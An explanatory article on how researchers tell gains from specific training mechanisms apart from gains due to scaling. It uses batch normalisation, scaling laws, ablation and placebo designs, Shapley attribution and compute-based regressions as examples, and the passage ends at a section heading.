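# How researchers attribute AI capability gains to specific training mechanisms or to general scaling

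## What counts as a capability gain, as scaling and as a mechanism?

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Newer models have generally scored higher than older ones on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Developers change many things at once between one model and the next, including the amount of computation, the data, the network design and the training procedure. Researchers who study attribution try to work out which of those changes produced an improvement, and how.

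A *capability gain* is a measured rise in what a model can do on a stated test under stated conditions. *Scaling* means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data or more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes), without otherwise changing the method. A *mechanism* is the process by which a cause produces a gain. Someone who says that a new technique "made the model better" is usually making three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that the model improved, that the technique caused the improvement, and that the technique works the way its inventors describe.

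### One technique, three claims

Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one across each small batch of training examples. Suppose an engineer adds it to an image classifier and also retunes the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Accuracy rises, so there is a gain. But if the old network does just as well with the new learning rate, batch normalisation did not cause the gain.

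Batch normalisation does help training, but the original explanation for why it helps failed when tested. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, argued in 2015 that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the constant change in a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained the same image network with and without batch normalisation, and the version with it consistently trained faster. They then added random noise after each batch normalisation layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step, which made the layer inputs less stable than in the network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the network without normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped the network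 without normalisation from training entirely.

They proposed instead that batch normalisation speeds up training by making the loss surface smoother, so that a direction of improvement computed at one point stays reliable over a longer step. Other normalisation methods smoothed the surface to a similar degree and helped about as much, even though they made the layer inputs less stable than they were with no normalisation. This evidence is much stronger than any for internal covariate shift. Smoothness may still not account for the whole speed-up, since a property that appears wherever training goes well may only accompany the real cause.

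Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used the same case to argue more broadly that papers present speculation as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in distributions that their account relies on, so nobody could say definitely whether it was true. Later authors nonetheless repeated it as well-known fact. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticized Steinhardt's own earlier claim that high dimensionality gives an attacker more room, because he had run no experiments on dimensionality.

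Their other relevant complaint is that papers fail to identify where an empirical gain came from. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2018 study in which Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined a series of published advances in language modelling. The original papers had credited new network architectures, but Melis and his co-authors found that the improvements came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for the learning process. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design hardly altered since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt blame such misattribution partly on peer reviewers' preference for novelty. They recommend ablations, experiments that remove one component and keep the rest fixed, though they add that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

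### The stages at which a gain can arise

A capability gain in a language model has more possible causes, because training happens in stages and each stage starts from the network the previous stage produced.

In *pre-training*, developers feed the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. *Mid-training* continues this training on narrower, selected data, often code, mathematics and examples of instructions. The term is new and has no agreed meaning. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces its reported first appearance to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition that covers any phase between pre-training and post-training. These stages produce the *base model*.

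*Post-training* is all training after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers provide prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. This differs little from pre-training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives formulas showing that both maximise the log-probability of the next token, but pre-training does so over whole documents and fine-tuning over the answer alone. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model generates its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. When a program can check the answers, as with arithmetic or code, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

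*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail, for a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days, the first nine or so on 512 graphics processors and the rest on 1,024. Mid-training, in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, took about a day and a half. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

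The name of a training stage is a poor guide to what the model learned in it, because the stages overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into their mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open model family, used a final round of supervised fine-tuning to fix gaps found in testing, such as unfamiliar formats in the software around an agent.

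### What loss and benchmark scores measure

Researchers measure progress in two main ways. One is *loss*, the model's average error in predicting text. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on that token. Lower loss is better, and a model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero on it.

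A *benchmark score* is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right. It is closer to what people care about, but messier. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models can score at chance on some tasks and that differences between them are often hard to tell from noise, so they pooled scores over clusters of related tasks and dropped some noisy ones. Scores also change for reasons unrelated to ability. The training data may contain test questions (contamination), or a better-suited prompt template may raise the score more than the training did.

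*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. It also cites Lourie's earlier work, in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved reliably with scale. These results are compatible because equal loss can be good evidence that two models have the same capabilities, even if it doesn't let researchers predict what those capabilities will be.

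### The scaling law

Loss has one great attraction, which is that it falls in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
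- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a network of limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training, a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.
- A and B set how large those two shortfalls are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink.

The published constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and doubling the data removes about 22% of the data term. Each further doubling lowers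 the loss by less, and no amount of parameters or data brings it below E.

The formula also predicts how best to divide a compute budget. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount must trade model size (N) against data (D). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

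This comparison changed more than the balance of model size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), stored its weights more precisely during training and drew on a slightly different mix of data. Hoffmann and colleagues' side experiments showed that the newer optimiser gave better models. A smaller comparison they ran at equal compute makes their attribution to the balance of size and data safer. In it, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, near the size they recommended, beat one of 4.74 billion, near the size that an earlier scaling law recommended.

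### Why "scale did it" is only half an answer

The formula describes a regularity but not the process that produces it. Hoffmann and colleagues derived its general shape by splitting a model's error into a part due to limited size and a part due to limited training, but this doesn't explain why the error shrinks at the rate it does. The theory available to them suggested exponents of about one half, while their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that the two-variable formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than other methods. Attributing a gain to scale therefore identifies a cause without explaining how it produced the gain.

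Theorists have several candidates for the missing part. In the more established view, the loss falls along a power law because the frequencies of facts and patterns in language follow one, with some common and many rare, and the model learns the common ones first. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent with no adjustable parameters from two measured properties of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. The predictions matched the results of models they trained on two quite different collections of text.

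Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks to predict random walks on a random graph of about 8,000 nodes, a setting built to contain no power-law structure, and the loss still fell as a power law. This shows that a power law in the loss is not, by itself, evidence of a power law in the data. I would not read it as proof that language models improve for the same reason, because the exponents (about 1.0 for size and 0.75 for data) were much steeper than those Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for language.

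Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and attribute the exponents to specific mechanisms in the network. They argue that loss falls with training time because of the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. It falls with width because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and a wider network has less interference. It falls with depth because many similar layers average out one another's errors. Their formula, which has separate terms for time, width and depth, also fits the Chinchilla data well, so accounts that propose different processes can fit the same curve.

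Closer measurement leaves gaps in both the interference and depth accounts. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, compared the interference account with four families of open models and found a fitted exponent for width of 0.91, near the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, accepts this as support for an interpretation of the network's output layer, but not as identifying what drives the loss through the rest of the network. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), earlier evidence for the depth account did not explain why the layers should behave alike.

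### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of progress depend on why loss falls during training. If it falls because the model keeps meeting new patterns in new text, a shortage of fresh text will eventually slow progress. Liu and Gore think that pre-training is limited mainly by the number of optimisation steps. If they are right, developers who have enough data of sufficient quality and variety could keep lowering the loss by reusing it. Both explanations fit past results, but they predict different outcomes when fresh text runs short, which is the case forecasters want to know about.

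Decisions about what to build also depend on how gains are attributed. Barkeshli and colleagues hope that knowing what sets the exponents would let researchers raise them, so that every later increase in compute would improve models more. Liu and Gore expect ordinary changes to architecture and data to leave the exponents unchanged, and advise working on the coefficients. Developers also have to judge ideas on small models before paying to train large ones, and an idea that does better in a small test may only have had luckier hyperparameter settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four settings at each model size, they could not see the scaling law. They needed 256 to estimate it accurately. In their random searches, 7.9% of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

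Safety assessment raises the same problem. Suppose a model fails a test of some dangerous skill before reinforcement learning and passes it afterwards. These scores don't show whether reinforcement learning created the skill or only made an existing skill easier to bring out. If it created the skill, developers should monitor that stage, and publishing the base model may be fairly harmless. If the skill was already there, anyone with the base model has most of what they need to obtain it, and developers should instead address the risk when choosing pre-training and mid-training data.

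## What evidence shows that a mechanism, and not something else, caused a gain?

A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about causes, because several things usually change between the two measurements. The philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003 what a better comparison needs. On his account, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X, where the intervention must affect Y only through X. The engineer who added batch normalisation and retuned the learning rate together broke this condition, because the new learning rate could also affect the score. Older theories of this kind centred on free human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action is inadequate for this role and that the notion of an intervention works better.

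Woodward's condition identifies causes, but to find a mechanism, researchers also have to know what happens between the cause and its effect. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, explain how experiments can establish this, using the example of a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a particular neuron is part of the mechanism, an experimenter can check whether silencing it stops the worm from retreating when touched, whether stimulating it makes the worm retreat without a touch, and whether it fires when the worm is touched normally and retreats. If all three are true, the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat, which is what Craver and his co-authors mean by being part of the mechanism.

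In an earlier version of this account, which Craver published in 2007, experimenters manipulate the whole mechanism and observe the part. Critics objected that nobody can change a whole without also changing its parts, so Woodward's condition can never be met. Kistler agrees in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*. The 2021 version avoids this problem because the experimenter changes only what starts the process. Experiments on AI training already have this form. The change in method comes first, then the proposed mechanism, which can be measured, and then the score.

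### Removing a component, and adding it alone

An ablation tests whether a gain depends on a component. If the score falls when researchers train the model without it, the component contributed something in that setting, but the test doesn't show how. A component can also be necessary without explaining much. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal axle turns. The bicycle won't move without it, but nobody can drive a bicycle by adjusting the bracket. Similarly, a language model fails without a working tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but an unchanged tokeniser doesn't explain why this year's model is better than last year's.

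Experimenters partly decide what counts as one component. Batch normalisation both normalises its inputs and applies a learned rescaling, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) describes experiments that try to separate the two. Researchers can also switch off or alter components inside a trained model, using methods like those surveyed in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This tests what the trained model relies on, which may differ from what it needed during training.

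The opposite test adds the component alone to the old system to see whether it is enough to produce the gain. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) did this in *Batch Normalization* with the image classifier Inception. They counted the training steps each version needed to reach 72.2% accuracy, the original's best.

| Version | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
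| Batch normalisation added, nothing else changed | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalisation, 5 times the learning rate, six other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| As above, with 30 times the original learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalisation alone cut the number of steps by more than half. The paper's abstract credits it with a 14-fold reduction, but that figure comes from the third row. That version also had a higher learning rate, more thorough shuffling of the training examples, a weaker penalty on large weights and no dropout (a technique that randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting), among other changes. No row separates the effects of these changes, so the table doesn't show how much of the extra speed came from the learning rate.

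### Placebos and doses

Adding a component nearly always adds other things too, such as parameters, computation or randomness. A placebo control keeps those extras and removes only the ingredient thought to cause the gain. For example, if a model's score rises after fine-tuning on worked solutions to mathematics problems, its developers may think it learned from the correct reasoning. A placebo run would train the model on solutions of the same length and format, but with the steps scrambled. If the score rises just as much, correct reasoning did not cause the gain, and the model may only have learned how to lay out its answers. Random rewards serve as a placebo in reinforcement learning, as a later section describes.

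A placebo that produces no gain is harder to interpret, because training on scrambled steps could teach the model to make mistakes, which would make the real solutions look more effective than they are. Researchers therefore also need to test the model without fine-tuning, to see whether the placebo made it worse.

Researchers can also vary the dose of an ingredient. If a higher dose produces a larger gain, coincidence becomes less likely, but anything else that rises with the dose would produce the same pattern. For example, doubling the number of worked solutions may also double the number of training steps. Whether a higher dose appears to help can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. The last two rows of Ioffe and Szegedy's results differ only in the learning rate, and the higher rate made the network slower to reach 72.2% accuracy but raised its best accuracy by 1.8 percentage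 points.

The size of the change also matters when researchers manipulate the supposed mechanism directly. Craver and colleagues require the amounts in such a test to overlap with those that occur in normal operation. For example, brushing a worm's head with a hair makes a touch neuron fire faster, and severely overstimulating that neuron can kill it, but this doesn't show that brushing a worm kills its neurons.

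### Testing the step in between

Batch normalisation is a good case for these tests because its inventors, Ioffe and Szegedy, named a specific intermediate step. They thought that internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs during training, slows learning because the layer has to keep adapting. The problem is worst with sigmoid units, whose output flattens for large positive or negative inputs. If the inputs drift into the flat region, the gradient used to update the parameters almost disappears, and learning slows.

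For each activation x (a value that one of the network's units computes), batch normalisation computes

x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε), then y = γx̂ + β

The mean and variance are those of the current batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, so it can undo the normalisation wherever that works better.

Ioffe and Szegedy had little direct evidence that batch normalisation improves accuracy by steadying the inputs to a network's units. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units to recognise handwritten digits, and plotted how the inputs to one typical unit changed during training. With batch normalisation, the inputs were steadier and the network was more accurate. The result would be the same if batch normalisation steadied the inputs but improved accuracy for a different reason.

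"Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift" reports having "verified that the reduction in internal covariate shift" lets deep sigmoid networks train. A version of Inception with sigmoid units and batch normalisation reached 69.8% accuracy, while one without it never did better than chance. But the experiment varied batch normalisation, not the shift, so it is strong evidence that the technique works and almost no evidence of why.

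Santurkar and colleagues tested both links in the proposed chain. To test the first, that batch normalisation reduces the shift, they compared a layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers that precede it. The two gradients differ if the earlier updates change the layer's task. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had as much shift as networks without it, or more. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network with no nonlinear units. The plain version had almost no shift. The normalised version trained far better, even though its two gradients were almost uncorrelated.

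Their noise experiment tested the second link, whether reducing shift produces the benefit, by keeping batch normalisation but preventing it from reducing the shift. It randomly offset each unit's normalised values by up to half a standard deviation in either direction and randomly stretched them by up to 25%, with small further variations between examples. Nearly all of the benefit remained, which is easier to interpret than a loss would have been, because either the shift or some other harm from the noise could have caused a loss.

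The other normalisation methods that Santurkar and colleagues tried are close to a placebo control. They rescaled activations by one of several measures of their average size, without fixing the variance. They worked about as well as batch normalisation, even though they lacked the feature that should produce the gain according to the covariate-shift theory.

Together these results refute the claim that batch normalisation helps by keeping the mean and variance of layer inputs steady, at least for the networks tested. The noise test used one standard image network, one set of small photographs and one noise setting. Its result is also consistent with a weaker version of the theory, that batch normalisation may help a network tolerate shift without reducing it. The same noise stopped the plain network from training, so unstable inputs can do harm. In the normalised network, the next batch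 normalisation layer re-centres and rescales its inputs, which removes part of the disturbance before it travels further.

*Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) similarly holds that the technique's success can be explained without the shift, though it does not deny that the shift exists. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original explanation seems not to be valid, but adds that it was no vaguer than thousands of other claims made in machine learning every year. That comparison is fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, but it also suggests that many of those other claims may be unreliable.

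### Was the replacement tested as severely?

The smoothness explanation has not faced an equally hard test. There is good evidence for its first link, that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. Santurkar and colleagues moved along the gradient from many points in training and measured how much the gradient changed on the way. Early in training, the change was close to a hundred times smaller with batch normalisation. They also proved a bound for a single layer. If σ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs before normalisation, and g² is the squared size of the plain network's gradient with respect to those outputs, the normalised network's squared gradient is at most

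(γ²/σ²) × (g² − two terms that are never negative)

So the loss changes more gently whenever γ is no larger than σ, and σ tends to be large in practice.

The evidence for the second link, that smoothness speeds up training, is mainly that the two appear together. Santurkar and colleagues did not keep batch normalisation while making the surface rough again, which would have been the counterpart of their noise experiment. They also did not report how smooth the surface was in the noisy network. The smoothness explanation has a theorem and better measurements than the covariate shift explanation had in 2015, but its key causal step was about as untested.

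When researchers can't block the intermediate step, they can still test it with a prediction that rival explanations don't make. In *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) calculated how far batch normalisation flattens the loss surface and derived the highest learning rate at which training should still converge. Their experiments supported the predicted limit. They also found that networks with smaller values of γ reached a lower loss after the same amount of training. This is the result to expect if more smoothness speeds up training, since a smaller γ lowers the bound above, but it isn't conclusive because γ also changes the size of the signals passed to later layers.

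The numerical prediction is stronger evidence than the fact that batch normalisation permits higher learning rates, because another mechanism also explains the higher rates. If all the weights feeding a normalised layer are multiplied by a number a, the layer's output stays the same, but the gradient for those weights becomes a times smaller. When large steps make the weights grow, later steps therefore change their direction less, which in effect lowers the learning rate automatically. Ioffe and Szegedy had already noted how scaling the weights affects the output and the gradient, and *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) develops this into a theory.

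A later result counts against the idea that batch normalisation helps only by allowing larger steps. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) compared residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, with and without batch normalisation at many batch sizes. The normalised networks could tolerate higher learning rates. With small batches, however, both kinds worked best at learning rates far below the highest they could tolerate, and the normalised networks were still better. If larger steps were the only benefit, normalisation should have given no advantage there. Smoothness might help in some other way, but that would need separate evidence.

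The paper argues instead that batch normalisation pushes each block towards passing its input through unchanged. A thesis, *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), describes work that removed the normalisation layers and imitated their effect, either by changing the initial weights or by adding a scaling parameter to the residual connection. The results were similar to those of normalised networks. This comes close to testing the proposed mechanism separately from batch normalisation, which was never done for the smoothness explanation. On present evidence, batch normalisation probably works through more than one mechanism, and which matters most depends on the architecture and the batch size.

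### When causes work together

All these tests become harder to interpret when the effect of one change depends on another. For example, a model might score 40 on a benchmark, 50 with change A alone, 45 with change B alone, and 70 with both. If the two gains added up, the score with both would be 55. The other 15 points come from the interaction between A and B, and appear only when both are present.

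Suppose changes A and B together raise a model's score by 30 points. Adding only A to the original model raises the score by 10, and adding only B raises it by 5. Removing A from the finished model lowers the score by 25, and removing B lowers it by 20. All of these measurements are correct, but the losses measured by ablating the finished model add up to 45 points, while the gains from adding each change alone add up to 15.

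The Shapley value divides a gain into shares that add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. A adds 10 if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is 17.5. B adds 5 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 12.5.

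These shares divide credit by convention. Averaging the orders splits the 15 interaction points equally, but an equal split doesn't follow from the four scores. The same scores, and so the same Shapley shares, could also come from quite different mechanisms. A might be better data that only the larger network in B can fully use, or B might be a faster optimiser that works well only once A has made training stable. The shares are also of little use for practical decisions. A developer deciding whether to drop A needs to know that it adds 25 points when B is present, and one who can make only one change needs to know that A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 5.

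The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) draws a related distinction between aggregates, whose properties are simple sums of their parts' properties, and organised systems, whose parts interact to do something none could do alone. Credit for a gain can be divided cleanly among the parts only in an aggregate, and Inception was clearly not one. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold in the original network, its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them. With batch normalisation and the other changes, the version that reached 72.2% fastest used that same learning rate. The effect of the higher rate depended on the other changes, so no single figure can represent its contribution. The section on training methods covers later measurements of interactions among changes to language-model architectures.

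### When one cause can replace another

Redundancy misleads researchers in the opposite direction. Suppose the model scores 40 without either change and 60 with A, with B or with both. Removing either one alone from the finished model leaves the score at 60, so both would look useless in an ablation study, although together they account for the whole 20-point gain. Shapley averaging would give each 10 points, which hides that either could have supplied all 20. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself. An experimenter who removed one would usually find no change unless she put the body under real strain.

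Ioffe and Szegedy similarly found that local response normalisation, an older technique that had helped the original Inception, was no longer necessary once they added batch normalisation. Someone who ablated the older technique only in the newer network would have thought it had never helped. Santurkar and colleagues avoided residual networks for the same kind of reason, because these networks seem to provide several of the benefits of batch normalisation by other means, which would have made its own effect harder to isolate.

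Testing changes in combination addresses both problems. Removing A and B together would reveal the redundancy, and the interaction above was visible only because all four combinations had scores. But the number of combinations doubles with each change. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, whereas removing them one at a time takes only eleven runs, counting the complete model. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that limited computing power can make even ordinary ablations impractical. For a large language model, where a single run may take weeks, researchers usually have to test only a few combinations or work with much smaller models.

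## How much of the improvement does training compute account for?

Few developers can afford such tests on a leading language model, but a public record lists the release dates, test scores and known or estimated training compute of several hundred models. Researchers have used it to estimate how much scores rise with compute, and have attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods and data.

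### Compute as a unit of measurement

It is hard to compare a better method directly with more training compute, so these studies express the method's benefit as an amount of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to do this for improvements added after training, such as better prompting. The same steps work for other changes. Researchers measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the improvement and with it, then estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the improvement would need to match the better result. The *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C. It applies only to the model family in which it was measured, because families differ in how fast they improve with compute, and it may not hold at other scales.

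*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better methods and data since some starting date. The idea is useful because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, explains, a better method lets a developer act as if it had a larger budget. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before, with methods that have a compute-equivalent gain of 3, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Since the two factors multiply, researchers can divide the credit by comparing logarithms. In this example, compute accounts for log 10 / log 30, or 68%, of the growth.

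### Compute and a remainder

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, but replaced the numbers of parameters and training tokens with "effective" numbers that grow by a constant percentage each year. The best-fitting growth rates measure how fast methods and training data improved. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

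At that pace, improvements in methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which is slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. When Ho and his co-authors compared particular pairs of models using Shapley shares, they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to compute. They cautioned that they did not observe a 22,000-fold gain directly in their data. They also estimated that the transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models, provided a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

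Better methods and more training compute have usually arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing only models trained with the same methods and data. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, on which the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. They then measured how much capability rose with compute within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models per generation. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 units.

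After subtracting this effect, they found that the leading models still improved by about 0.30 units a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would require about 6 times as much compute each year. But this figure depends heavily on the slope within each generation. The LLaMA 2 slope gives a factor of 4, while the flatter LLaMA 3.1 slope gives 20, because compute explains less of the improvement when the slope is flatter. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

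By these estimates, compute accounts for about half of progress at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At the average LLaMA slope, this growth adds 0.27 capability units a year, slightly less than the 0.30 from everything else. Compute's share would be about a third using the LLaMA 3.1 slope and just over half using the LLaMA 2 slope.

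### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute much more of the credit. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

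The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a score of 90% has about 2.2. The period term has one value for each of three release periods and represents progress shared across the field. The developer term represents a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", over small developers. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. On this basis, models from the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match models from the last. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same developer also differed widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the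 10th.

Mertens and his co-authors attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Their figures for the leading model are 77% in the first period and 88% in the last. These percentages describe the level of performance, not the improvement between the two models. The table below shows the contributions they calculated for the improvement, in log-odds. Its right-hand column instead compares small models with similar scores.

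| Contribution | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

A simplified calculation illustrates why compute dominates at the frontier. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the training compute of Llama 2 70B, which contributes 0.79 × log₁₀(5,000), or about 2.92, to the rise. The 7.5-fold shared progress contributes 0.79 × log₁₀(7.5), or about 0.69. If these were the only two influences, compute would account for 81% of the rise, but the calculation leaves out the effects of the developer and the individual model.

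The split is less clear in percentage points because it depends on which factor is counted first. Shared progress alone would raise Llama 2's score from 30% to about 46%, a gain of 16 points. If the extra compute came first, it would raise the score to 89%, and shared progress would then add only 5 points.

### How secure is the frontier figure?

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on which models count as the frontier. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the data for the first period, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, it would have grown about 13-fold in the roughly 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Using the regression's slope, that growth would account for a gain of 0.88 log-odds, compared with 0.69 from shared progress. Compute's share would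 fall from 81% to 56%, close to the result from the LLaMA families. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies therefore comes from the choice of starting model.

GPT-4.5's training compute is also uncertain because OpenAI has not published it. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.AI. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall by 0.79 and the model's own contribution would rise from −1.3 to about −0.5. GPT-4.5 may therefore look inefficient partly because the estimate is too high.

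Mertens and his co-authors repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from that website. DeepSeek V3 became the leading model, and compute still contributed most, at 1.5 log-odds compared with 0.7 for shared progress. The four contributions in that version add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact split.

The slope of 0.79 isn't stable across model sizes. It was 1.10 among the 61 smaller models from major developers and 0.47 among their 61 larger models. With the lower slope, 5,000 times more compute adds 1.7 log-odds instead of 2.9. Shared progress among the larger models, converted in the same way, is equivalent to about 51 times more compute instead of 7.5. Estimates from 61 models are imprecise, but these models are the nearest to the frontier, and better methods could account for considerably more of their improvement.

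The period term is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so according to the regression, all the shared progress came between the first two periods. The later stall may be real. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. Between mid-2024 and March 2025, this boundary hardly moved on MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, but it kept rising on difficult mathematics problems. Much of its data comes from the same public leaderboard that Mertens and his co-authors used, so the agreement on MMLU-Pro is weaker evidence than it would be if the datasets were independent.

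The answer also depends on what a test measures. In mathematics, Mertens and his co-authors estimated that shared progress had the same effect as using 11 times more compute, and that efficiency varied 186-fold between models. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematical ability.

### Why a regression can misplace the credit

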